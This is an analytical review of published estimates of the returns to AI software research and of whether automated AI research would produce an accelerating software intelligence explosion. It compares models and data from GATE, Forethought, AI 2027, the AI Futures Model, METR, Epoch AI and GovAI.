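The modellers note that the most reliable evidence usually concerns the ratio λ/β, or r, so they chose r and λ first and derived β. They read the 2024 survey as finding returns "on the order of 1.25" across several fields, including vision and chess. They took a λ of about 0.4 from the Stockfish fit, because chess had by far the best data. β is then 0.4/1.25, or 0.32, and users can set it anywhere from 0.1 to 1. If λ stays at 0.4, r falls from 4 to 0.4 across that range.

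The value of 1.25 is a rough reading across fields, not one of the survey's own estimates. It lies between 0.83 for chess and 1.44 for vision, and is about 50% higher than the chess figure, which Erdil and colleagues trusted most. Stockfish's β of 0.476 and a λ of 0.4 would have given an r of 0.84. *GATE* keeps the λ from chess but uses a β a third lower, which raises r above the threshold.

The simulation uses a ratio of 0.44 rather than 1.25. Research labour grows less than proportionally with spending, so the modellers multiply λ by 0.35, their estimate of how strongly labour responds to spending. This gives a λ of 0.14, which they divide by 0.32 to get the ratio. Doubling the research budget then speeds up software progress by about 10%, while each doubling of software efficiency slows it by about 20%. To keep the pace constant, spending would have to rise almost fivefold for each doubling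 of efficiency.

The 0.44, however, reflects what money buys while researchers are human and scarce, so it is not an estimate of r for automated research. The documentation describes lowering λ as a way to represent human bottlenecks, and there would be less reason to apply the discount of 0.35 if AI systems did the research. *GATE* also has no direct link from better software to more researchers. Better software makes existing compute more effective, which automates more tasks and raises output, and part of that output pays for research and new chips. The threshold of 1 for software improving itself on fixed hardware therefore does not apply to *GATE*'s results.

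The documentation is also inconsistent about these parameters. Its table of software inputs gives λ a default of 0.0625 and a lower bound of 0.14, but the text and the calculation of θ both use 0.14 as the default. The table probably swaps the two numbers. The limit on software is 10,000 times the 2025 level in the table and 100,000 times in the text. Growth slows as software approaches this limit, in proportion to the remaining distance on a logarithmic scale. With the lower limit, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would halve the growth rate that Jones's law gives. Epoch AI advises using the model for broad patterns and calls its quantitative predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable".

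### Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, August 2025) simulates the feedback loop. The simulation begins when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute then stays fixed, and research labour grows in proportion to software.

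The r in this model is a labour-only r. The median parameters are a λ of 0.6, a labour share of 0.5 and a β of 0.25, so:

labour-only r = (0.6 × 0.5) / 0.25 = 1.2

The corresponding all-input r is 2.4. Davidson and Houlden estimated r first and then chose values for these three parameters that agree with it, rather than measuring each one separately.

Their estimate of r uses the same adjustments as Davidson's comment from early 2025. Gains in capability and post-training raise the computer vision estimate from 1.4 to about 4, and corrections for experimental compute, hardware scale and worsening returns lower it to 1.2.

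Only the explanation of the last step has changed. The paper assumes three tenfold gains in software by 2030, each of which lowers r by 0.17, for a total reduction of 0.51. The comment had instead halved a larger figure without giving a reason. At the paper's rate of one tenfold gain every two years, three gains would take until 2031, but this error is small compared with the uncertainty in the other steps.

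Davidson and Houlden, like Eth and Davidson, count gains in capability towards r. They count a gain as a doubling of software if it is worth as much as running twice as many AI researchers in parallel. They assume that software, measured this way, has recently doubled every three months, compared with every six months for training efficiency including post-training.

Since this conversion is speculative, an appendix estimates r by counting only reductions in the compute needed to run models. Runtime efficiency improves more slowly than training efficiency, which lowers the estimate from 1.4 to about 1. Techniques such as distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) and storing numbers at lower precision then raise it to between 1 and 2. The paper concludes that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1. But the appendix leaves out the three downward corrections included in the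 main estimate. Applying only the corrections for experimental compute and hardware scale would reduce the range to about 0.4 to 0.8. An r above 1 therefore depends on counting gains in capability, unless those two corrections are much too large.

In their simulations, Davidson and Houlden draw r from the same distribution as in the comment, with bounds of 0.4 and 3.6. Their estimate of a roughly 60% chance that progress at first accelerates follows from these bounds, so it is no more reliable than the judgement used to choose them.

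As in Davidson's earlier work, r then falls steadily to zero at the limit of what software can achieve. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training efficiency can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching this limit. This includes 2 to 6 to match the efficiency of human learning and another 4 to 10 to go beyond it. They admit that the estimate involves a lot of guesswork. They treat each order of magnitude as a year of AI progress at recent rates.

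An r that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, or after about two years' worth of progress if the limit is 11 years' worth away. Even before that, progress accelerates only slightly. With the median parameters, each of the first doublings takes about 3% less time than the one before.

### How much r matters compared with the initial speed-up

Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. These estimates depend on r and on how much faster software progress becomes as soon as AI takes over the research. For that initial speed-up, they use a range from 2 to 32 times the recent pace, with a median of 8.

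The evidence for this range is mostly opinion. When five researchers were asked for the overall effect, their answers implied a software speed-up of about 10 times. When they estimated each source of improvement separately, the implied figure rose to 28. A calculation based on interviews about working with less compute gave 21. A simple economic model, using the same λ and labour share as r, gave 15. The paper's median is lower than all of these because weaker AI systems may already have made some of the easier gains.

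Software accounts for half of recent AI progress in the model, so making three years of overall progress in one year requires software to advance six times as fast as it recently has. If r were always exactly 1 and the limit never mattered, the pace would stay at its initial level, and the chance of each result would depend only on the initial speed-up. The table compares this simple calculation with the published simulations.

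| AI progress | Software speed needed | Chance if the initial pace simply continues | Chance in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years in 1 year | 6 times | 60% | 57% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 20 times | 17% | 18% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 18 times | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 60 times | 0% | 12% |

The initial speed-up alone almost reproduces both one-year results, because the simulations in which r makes progress accelerate roughly offset those in which it makes progress slow down. But feedback nearly doubles the chance of three years' progress in four months, and ten years' progress in that time occurs only with feedback.

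The close match in the first two rows depends on a distribution for r that is centred near 1. If r were 0.6 and the loss from working in parallel had its median value, an initial speed-up of 8 would produce only about 1.6 years of progress in the first year, instead of 4 at a constant pace. Even the maximum speed-up of 32 would produce about 2.7 years, less than the three in the headline. The 60% would therefore be wrong if r is well below 1, even if everything else in the model is right.

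Davidson and Houlden do not vary r on its own while drawing the other parameters from their distributions. The closest they come is a variant that simulates the gradual improvement of AI before full automation, and so omits the final reduction in r for returns worsening by 2030. The median r rises to 1.7, with a range of 0.57 to 5.1. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changes, at 59%, while the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%. Some of that increase occurs because the variant also assumes a more distant limit on software. A second variant, in which developers use part of each gain to shorten training runs, hardly changes any result.

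In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), the AI Futures Project objected to this way of estimating r. It called most of the adjustments "ad-hoc" and the number of parallel workers a much less natural unit than the quality of research decisions. The first criticism is fair, since a chain of multipliers ending in 1.2 looks more exact than the judgements in it. But Davidson and Houlden had already called their model "a glorified BOTEC" (a back-of-the-envelope calculation) and told readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. They say they estimated r directly, instead of estimating its components, because the available evidence consists of growth rates for inputs and outputs, whose ratio is r. That is reasonable for the initial 1.4, but it does not justify the five adjustments that follow.

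### AI 2027 and an r inferred from a guess

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. The accompanying *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long it would take to get from a "superhuman coder" to superintelligence. A superhuman coder matches a leading company's best engineer on any coding task and is much faster and cheaper. The median estimate is about one year, with no increase in training compute.

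One simulation divided the takeoff period into milestones. For each milestone, it used estimates of how long human researchers would take to reach it without help from AI, and how much AI would speed up the work. It then raised the speed-up gradually from one milestone to the next.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, some of the time estimates for human researchers relied on a parameter called r, which controlled diminishing returns. The forecasters "crudely estimated" r from their own figure for the first stage, the time humans would need to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best researchers. This r therefore came from a judgement about one milestone, not directly from data on research input and software progress.

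The December post reports the strength of the feedback as a different number, b. This is the time AI takes to double its contribution to the speed of research, divided by the time the previous doubling took. Under Jones's law with fixed compute, b is related to r as follows:

b = 2^(1/r − 1)

The post gives b for *AI 2027* as about 0.7 in one place and 66% in another, which implies an r of about 2.1 to 2.5 by this formula. This r is only an approximate equivalent, because the simulation moved between fixed milestones and did not follow Jones's law throughout.

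An r in that range is well above Forethought's median but within its distribution, which assigns a 17% to 25% probability to higher values. In their own rough comparison, Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*.

A separate model for *AI 2027*, which forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive, had no diminishing returns. If AI doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, which amounts to setting β to zero. The modellers write that they had not noticed this assumption. In the new model they corrected it and lowered their estimates of how much early AI systems speed up research, which moved the forecast back by about two years. They also assumed slower growth in compute and staff, added experimental compute as a research input, and revised other parameters, which moved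 it back by about three more. With Lifland's median parameters, the forecast date moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

### Research taste takes the place of r

The AI Futures Model, which the December post introduces, has no single parameter for r. It divides research into coding, experimental compute and research taste. Coding and compute determine how many experiments a company can run, and taste determines how much it gains from each:

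research effort = taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of A = A^(−β) × research effort

Coding and compute are harder to substitute for each other here than in the Cobb-Douglas formula. As coding becomes abundant, compute limits the number of experiments, and further improvements in coding add less and less. The modellers therefore expect better taste to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion.

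Taste improves as models improve. If each doubling of effective compute produces m doublings of taste, and compute and coding stay fixed, the growth rate of software becomes proportional to A^(m−β). Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, which the modellers call a "taste-only singularity". The ratio m/β therefore has the same threshold of 1 as r.

The post does not report this ratio, but a footnote allows a calculation. In Lifland's median case, each doubling of AI's contribution takes 20% longer than the last when only taste improves. The footnote gives the formula 2^((0.315/0.248) − 1), which equals 1.21, but does not label its two numbers. They match the condition for acceleration if 0.315 is β and 0.248 is m. The implied ratio is then:

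m/β = 0.248 / 0.315 = 0.79

This is slightly lower than the model's full labour-only r would be, because automated coding also contributes. Even so, Lifland's median case has moved from clear acceleration in *AI 2027* to a mild slowdown.

The value of m depends on how much better the best human researchers are than typical ones and on how quickly AI moves up that scale. According to a commenter who had discussed the model with the team, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. With an m of 0.248, a tenfold increase in effective compute improves AI's research taste by about 1.35 human standard deviations. Progress would slow down below about 1.7 and accelerate above it. That threshold is only about a third of a standard deviation higher, and nobody has measured research taste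 in AI systems well enough to tell which side of it the true value is on.

To estimate the speed of improvement, the modellers looked at how quickly AI systems had moved from ordinary to top human performance on various other measures. They say most of the difference from *AI 2027* probably comes from this estimate. *AI 2027* already explicitly included the gap between top and typical researchers, and they consider the new value of β fairly favourable to rapid progress. The new estimate uses more systematic evidence than a guess about one milestone, but it depends on the assumption that research taste will improve like the skills for which data exist.

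The simulations vary widely around the median case. Progress accelerates through taste alone in 38% of them, compared with 58% of Forethought's draws of r. The acceleration is at least as strong as in *AI 2027* in 17% of the simulations, compared with about 25% of Forethought's draws, assuming r is 2.1 in *AI 2027*.

The two models and *GATE* use similar values of β (0.315, 0.25 and 0.32), but this is partly a coincidence because they measure software in different units. The ratio is a better basis for comparison because it doesn't change if a modeller rescales software and adjusts both exponents to match.

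Takeoff in the AI Futures Model can still be fast with a ratio below 1, because compute keeps growing. The model gives a 26% chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60% in his overall view, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. He also expects companies with abundant AI labour to move towards research that needs less experimental compute. This shift would raise labour-only r, but neither his model nor Forethought's includes it.

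Kokotajlo likewise expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts. He also thinks disputes about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about particular parameters. He wanted to look again at the conditions for a software-only explosion.

### What changed in 2026

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) tested how much the complexity of the AI Futures Model mattered. METR, a research organisation that measures which tasks AI systems can complete, found that the conclusions were fairly robust to simplification. Of the parameters it varied, a higher β and a slower spread of automation delayed 99% automation the most. Diminishing returns therefore affect when AI takes over research as well as what happens afterwards. METR projects that software efficiency will improve between a thousandfold and a hundred-million-fold by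 2035. It calls its estimates of algorithmic progress "still highly uncertain" and lists measuring that progress as one of the forecast's two main uncertainties.

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reports that his median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that at least equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved earlier by about a year and a half.

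The main new data came from METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take people. METR had released a new version of the measure, and the time horizon had kept growing rapidly with newer models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thinks automated coding requires, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

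The reasons listed in Kokotajlo's update bring forward the date when the feedback loop could begin. None of them concerns β or the rate at which research taste improves, so they don't change the estimate of whether the loop would accelerate on fixed compute. An earlier start could still shorten the takeoff. In the comments on the December post, one of the modellers explained that compute grows more slowly in the model's later years, so new hardware speeds up an earlier takeoff more.

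## Language-model papers and laboratory spending as data (2025)

None of these simulations used an r estimated from data on language-model research. In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill estimated values of r for language models from public data. Their article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter and on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Measuring research input by counting papers gives an r of almost 2, and measuring it by combining OpenAI's compute spending with its staff numbers gives slightly less than 1. Holding experimental compute fixed reduces both values to a third of their size, so both are below 1.

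### Counting papers

OpenAlex, the database of academic papers used for the 2024 author counts, labels each paper with the concepts it covers. Ho and Whitfill used these labels to count the papers published each year in three fields. They counted papers rather than people so that researchers who publish more would count for more.

| Field | OpenAlex concepts | Median r | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
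| Computer vision | Computer vision (C31972630) and deep learning (C108583219) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning (C97541855) | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | Natural language processing (C204321447) and deep learning (C108583219) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

The medians and intervals are attributed to the article's results table and are best treated as provisional. The article's text gives only the general pattern, in which all three central values exceed 1, language models have the highest, and the whole interval for language models lies above 1. However, the interval widths are consistent with what is expected from the method. The top of the vision interval is 2.9 times the bottom, compared with 3.0 times in the 2024 survey.

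The estimate uses that survey's Bayesian method, with a similarly vague prior, because each field still has only one average rate of progress. For language models, that rate is a threefold gain in training efficiency each year, or 1.1 log points. The survey's median for vision was almost equal to the estimate from the growth-ratio shortcut. If the same holds for language models, a median of 1.89 implies that the number of language papers grew by about 0.58 log points a year, or nearly 80%.

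The vision value fell from 1.44 in 2024 to 1.26, and the reinforcement learning value fell from 1.58 to about 1.2, likely because the new estimates measure research input by counting papers instead of authors. If vision efficiency still grew by 0.93 log points a year, the new value implies that input grew by about 0.74 a year, compared with 0.64 for authors. The drop therefore probably has little to do with vision software itself, but it matters for forecasting because it lowers the probability that r exceeds 1 in vision from almost nine in ten to about three in four.

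The separate exponents are less believable than their ratio. Ho and Whitfill call earlier fits unrealistic because the estimated λ is above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. They hope the ratio is still reasonably accurate.

Paper counts also miss researchers who train models without publishing. If this group grew faster than the published literature, as seems likely when companies were hiring quickly, the count understates the growth of research input and makes the estimate of r too high.

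### OpenAI's staff and compute

The second method avoids papers by looking at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. It applies the growth-ratio shortcut, which assumes steady progress, to compute and staff combined. With compute's share of research spending written as s, this gives:

r = growth of efficiency / (s × growth of compute + (1 − s) × growth of staff)

Labour's weight is one minus the compute share because the method assumes that doubling both inputs doubles research input. Ho and Whitfill use these values:

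| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute | 1.3 log points a year (3.7-fold) | OpenAI's annual compute spending |
| Growth of staff | 0.85 log points a year (2.3-fold) | OpenAI's staff counts |
| Growth of training efficiency | 1.1 log points a year (3-fold) | Estimates for language models |
| Compute share | 0.67 | OpenAI's 2024 budget, adjusted |

The division is:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

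The compute share is the average of two calculations. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which puts the share at 59%. The share rises to about 75% when the calculation counts only research staff and includes their equity and a broader set of research costs. All-input r is 0.99 with the lower share and 0.93 with the higher one. The difference is small because compute and staff both grew quickly.

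The two language-model values of r differ by a factor of two, although both use the same rate of progress. The difference comes entirely from growth in the input, which was 1.15 log points a year at OpenAI and about 0.58 in the paper count. Compute accounts for three quarters of the input growth at OpenAI. If papers track only labour, and compute across the field grew as fast as it did at OpenAI, combining papers and compute with the same weights gives an r of 1.04. Under these assumptions, most of the difference comes from whether the input measure includes compute.

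OpenAI's count of all staff includes people in sales and support. If their numbers grew faster than the number of researchers, the estimate of r is too low. Because computing prices fell each year, the quantity of compute grew faster than the money spent on it. If the 1.3 is not adjusted for this, the estimate is too high.

### Holding experimental compute fixed

Both methods estimate all-input r, since Ho and Whitfill treat the paper count as a stand-in for labour and compute together. To get labour-only r, they apply the Cobb-Douglas conversion, which here multiplies each value by about one third. The intervals in the next table are also divided by three.

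| Estimate | All-input r | Labour-only r | 90% interval divided by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, papers | 1.89 | 0.63 | 0.36 to 1.07 |
| Computer vision, papers | 1.26 | 0.42 | 0.24 to 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning, papers | about 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.13 to 0.90 |
| Language models, OpenAI | 0.96 | 0.32 | |

Every central value is now below the threshold, and only the interval for language-model papers still reaches it. The intervals are too narrow because they leave out uncertainty about the compute share. The central value for language-model papers would be 0.77 with a compute share of 0.59, and 0.47 with a share of 0.75. It would exceed 1 only if the share were below 0.47, which is outside the range that OpenAI's budget suggests.

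Greenblatt's corrected figures gave a labour-only r of 0.9, almost three times the OpenAI value. A little over half of the difference comes from his compute share of 0.4, which he based partly on a poll. Putting that share into the OpenAI calculation doubles labour-only r to 0.64. His higher figure for efficiency growth and lower figure for labour growth account for the rest.

Greenblatt's share and the budget share measure slightly different things. A budget shows what a company pays for each input, which equals the input's contribution to research only if markets are competitive and the company spends its money well. If a company bought some of its compute for later needs, compute's share of the budget would overstate its present contribution. Greenblatt asked researchers about that contribution more directly, but his question was about a tenfold cut that few of them can have experienced.

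### Can labour replace compute?

The cut to a third assumes that researchers can make up for missing compute at the rate built into the Cobb-Douglas form. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure that rate in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and got opposite answers.

They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which describes how far a company shifts from one input to the other when relative prices change. If it is 2 and wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the company will use about 2% more compute per employee. Cobb-Douglas is the case where the elasticity is exactly 1. Their conditions for an explosion, rewritten in terms of r, are:

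| Elasticity | Effect of adding labour on fixed compute | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Labour can eventually take the place of compute | All-input r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Labour helps, at a steady discount | All-input r above 1/(1 − s) |
| Below 1 | Research effort reaches a ceiling | β below zero |

So in the long run the right correction could be no cut, a cut to a third, or a cut to zero. In the last case, software progress would accelerate only if improvements became easier to find as software got better. A human team of constant size would then also produce an explosion, a result Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

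The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The first version of the model uses these changes without adjustment and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that labour and compute can readily replace each other.

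The second version assumes that useful experiments must keep pace with the size of leading models, so it treats companies as buying a number of near-frontier experiments. Each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, because leading models grew faster than compute prices fell. Companies still spent a rising share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

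The data behind the second result are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. They warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the very close fit (an R² of 0.98) is little evidence for the model.

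The first result is also less secure than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu restrict the sample to DeepMind, which has the best wage data, the elasticity is 2.30, and from 2020 onwards it is 1.49. But it falls to 0.89 (standard error 0.10) when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, although this one puts the elasticity just below the dividing line of 1.

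If compute starts as two thirds of research spending, unlimited labour could raise research effort almost 30-fold before reaching the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.89, but by only about 5% at 0.1. The Cobb-Douglas cut would therefore be a decent guide for a while at 0.89, whereas at 0.1 progress would hit the ceiling almost immediately.

Eth and Davidson's argument that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs also bears on the choice between the two versions. If doubling software efficiency let the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, both inputs would double and the full all-input r would apply, whatever the elasticity. In the second version, the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same, because better algorithms raise the effective size of the leading training runs as much as they raise the effective compute for research. The choice therefore depends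 on whether research on fixed hardware would have to keep testing ideas at the largest scale available.

Later modelling has not settled this. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, omits experimental compute from the model and leaves the problem to future research.

### Which way the errors run

Ho and Whitfill are sceptical of their own numbers, partly because ideas may spill over from research they did not count. Residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, are common in language models, but the idea drew heavily on work in computer vision. OpenAI also uses ideas from university research, which its staff count and budget do not include.

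They suspect that leaving out academic research makes r too low. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in companies, so including universities would reduce the measured growth of input. The correction would have to be very large to raise the OpenAI estimate of labour-only r to 1. With the same compute share, total input would need to have grown by only about 44% a year, whereas OpenAI's more than tripled. Academic ideas may also deserve less weight, since nobody knows whether they work at the scale of leading models until a company tests them.

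Accounting for spillovers from other AI fields would not necessarily raise r. The 2024 survey found that the number of authors working on vision with deep learning grew by almost 90% a year. Adding them to the language researchers could make the combined input grow faster, which would lower r. It would also count many papers that contributed nothing to language models.

The shortcut also assumes that software progress has been constant. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for this quite weak, and say that reasoning models may have marked an acceleration. If progress was speeding up, the shortcut gives too low an r, and a long-run average of 1.1 log points would also understate the recent pace. The shortcut gives too high an r if progress was slowing, as it was in the Stockfish record.

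In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho raised his estimate of the yearly gain in training efficiency from threefold to around 10-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. He writes that this should raise estimates of r "several-fold". Under the growth-ratio shortcut, however, the change roughly doubles them, because the logarithm of 10 is 2.1 times the logarithm of 3. The next table shows the effect on the two language-model estimates.

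| Annual gain in training efficiency | All-input r, OpenAI | Labour-only r, OpenAI | Labour-only r, papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

At Ho's new central value, the estimate from papers is above the threshold even after the cut for fixed compute, but the estimate from OpenAI would exceed it only with a gain of more than 30-fold a year. Ho adds that progress may have been slower before the recent rise of post-training, so the 10-fold rate may not apply to the whole period over which the papers accumulated. He also reports Whitfill's objection that estimates like the threefold one ignore differences in software between companies. The true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, and r would fall in the same proportion.

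In the same essay, Ho gives a reason to think all such estimates are too high. Some improvements save more compute the larger the training run, so measured efficiency rises as companies scale up, even if nobody discovers anything new. Ho cites experiments that compare a modern transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older kind of network called an LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 FLOP implies a saving of more than 20,000-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for most of it.

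Jones's law attributes all of that gain to research, although much of it came from larger training runs, which would not be available in an explosion on fixed hardware. Davidson used a multiplier of 9/16 for a fixed scale of hardware to account for a similar effect. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the experiments used no more than 10^18 FLOP and the conclusion extrapolates from them by five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out gains from post-training and do not test the contribution of better data, which is taken from earlier literature. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he had thought, though he does not rule it out.

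Jones's law also sets no firm limit on parallel work, so with enough researchers it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes. Philip Trammell, an economist, has proposed a version in which the current state of software limits how much extra research can achieve. Ho and Whitfill consider this more realistic but harder to estimate. Epoch AI's list of its own work, *AI software progress*, includes a July 2026 report in which Trammell argues that limits on the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine work could hold back automated research.

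Treating better AI as a larger number of AIs could bias r in either direction. Greater intelligence might be worth far more to research than greater numbers, which would raise r. But Ho and Whitfill note that if intelligence is also the measure of progress, it has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r.

### The proposed experiments

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data using theory and statistics. They propose experiments on the two questions that matter most for their estimates.

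One question is how much software progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Published models differ in both, so the two effects are hard to separate by statistical comparison, but an experimenter can change one and hold the other constant. If data quality accounts for most of the gains, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely. But they point out that AI systems could improve data themselves, by filtering it, writing more varied problems or building environments for reinforcement learning. Interpreting the result would therefore also require knowing how well AI does this work without human help.

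The other is how much a shortage of compute slows research. They suggest randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. A company's records can't isolate this effect because companies with more compute also tend to hire more and better people, a problem that random assignment removes. The experiment would estimate compute's contribution directly, instead of relying on the share taken from OpenAI's budget. Varying the number of researchers as well would show how far labour can substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials for this purpose. They also hope to estimate λ and β, though not necessarily by the same method.

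A trial with small budgets would not show whether improvements found in small training runs also work in large ones. Ho and Whitfill therefore also want scaling experiments, which would apply the same algorithms in progressively larger runs. If the gains reliably carry over, researchers can do most of their work with little compute, and the first version of Whitfill and Wu's model is more accurate. The second version is more accurate if the gains often disappear or reverse, because researchers then need experiments near the frontier.

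These would be the most informative tests for r, but also the hardest to run. Checking whether an improvement works at the largest scale requires enough compute for a leading training run, which few organisations have. Ho and Whitfill therefore don't expect experiments to settle the question. They also suggest less demanding observational work, such as checking whether most software progress comes from laboratories with a lot of compute or from the same few researchers wherever they work.

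## Separate estimates for efficiency and capability (2026)

An automated research workforce can grow through efficiency, when the same chips can run more AI researchers, or through capability, when AI becomes able to do work that previously only people could do. Most estimates of r up to 2025 combined both into a single number. In October 2026, Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, estimated separate ratios of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. In his model, software progress keeps accelerating only if both ratios exceed 1.

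### Why Tadepalli splits r

Jones's law adds up all research input into one total, so enough weak researchers can match any strong one. Tadepalli objects that, under the law, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a mediocre model could replace a good one.

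Tadepalli instead treats research as a large set of tasks, some of which AI can do and the rest of which only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on those tasks, so it corresponds to inference efficiency. The tasks are complements, so extra work on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another.

Under these assumptions, the tasks left to people put a ceiling on research output, however much compute is available:

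ceiling = L · (human-only share)^(−1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers, and σ (sigma) measures how well extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. At σ = 0, extra work does not help at all. Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61 makes the exponent about −2.6. The ceiling is then about 6 times what the researchers could produce alone if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90%.

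Gains in efficiency bring research closer to the ceiling but do not raise it. Gains in capability raise the ceiling, but on their own they only spread a fixed number of automated researchers over more tasks. An explosion therefore needs both, and Tadepalli defines a return for each:

efficiency return = growth of inference efficiency / growth of research input

capability return = growth of the ceiling / growth of research input

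Each return, like r, is a number of doublings per doubling of cumulative research. The efficiency return is r for inference efficiency. In the long run, progress accelerates if the smaller return exceeds 1, but the larger one can matter more in the short run. While the tasks left to people are the main constraint, research output follows the ceiling, so progress could accelerate for a time even if the efficiency return is below 1.

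This split differs from the usual distinction between efficiency and capability. When a system gets better at a task it could already attempt, Eth and Davidson count the improvement as a capability gain. Tadepalli counts it as an efficiency gain, assuming that one outstanding result is worth some number of cheap, adequate ones. He concedes that he objects to the same assumption in the standard law, but finds it easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

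### The efficiency return

Tadepalli's central estimate uses growth rates in log points per year:

efficiency return = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of cumulative research then makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four measurements. Half the weight goes to a study of what it costs to reach a fixed score, using models that anyone can download, on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the fall in cost implies efficiency growth of 1.17 a year. The other half is split equally among the training efficiency of language models (0.99), the training efficiency of image classifiers (0.92) and the part of language-model progress that does not depend on the scale of training (0.09).

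Earlier estimates of r for AI relied mostly on training efficiency. The price study partly fixes this, but it covers only a small set of models over about a year and a half. Tadepalli therefore adds the three training measurements as a check, and they supply about a third of the final 0.92. The result is close to the rough value of 1 that Davidson and Houlden had obtained for the cost of running models.

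For research input, Tadepalli uses the growth in staff at leading AI companies since late 2022. The two halves of the ratio therefore cover different periods, as he acknowledges, and also different organisations, since the companies whose staff he counts mostly don't release their best models for download. Which staff he counts matters more than the dates. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. Using that rate would raise the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 4.4.

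Like other estimates based on headcount, 1.07 is not a labour-only r, because experimental compute grew along with staff.

### The capability return

Nobody has a public list of all AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli infers the trend from METR's time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes half the time. His formula is:

capability return = (k · s · growth of time horizon) / ((1 − σ) · growth of research input)

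| Input | Baseline | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | METR's trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days |
| s, software's share of that growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | Algorithmic progress compared with growth in training compute |
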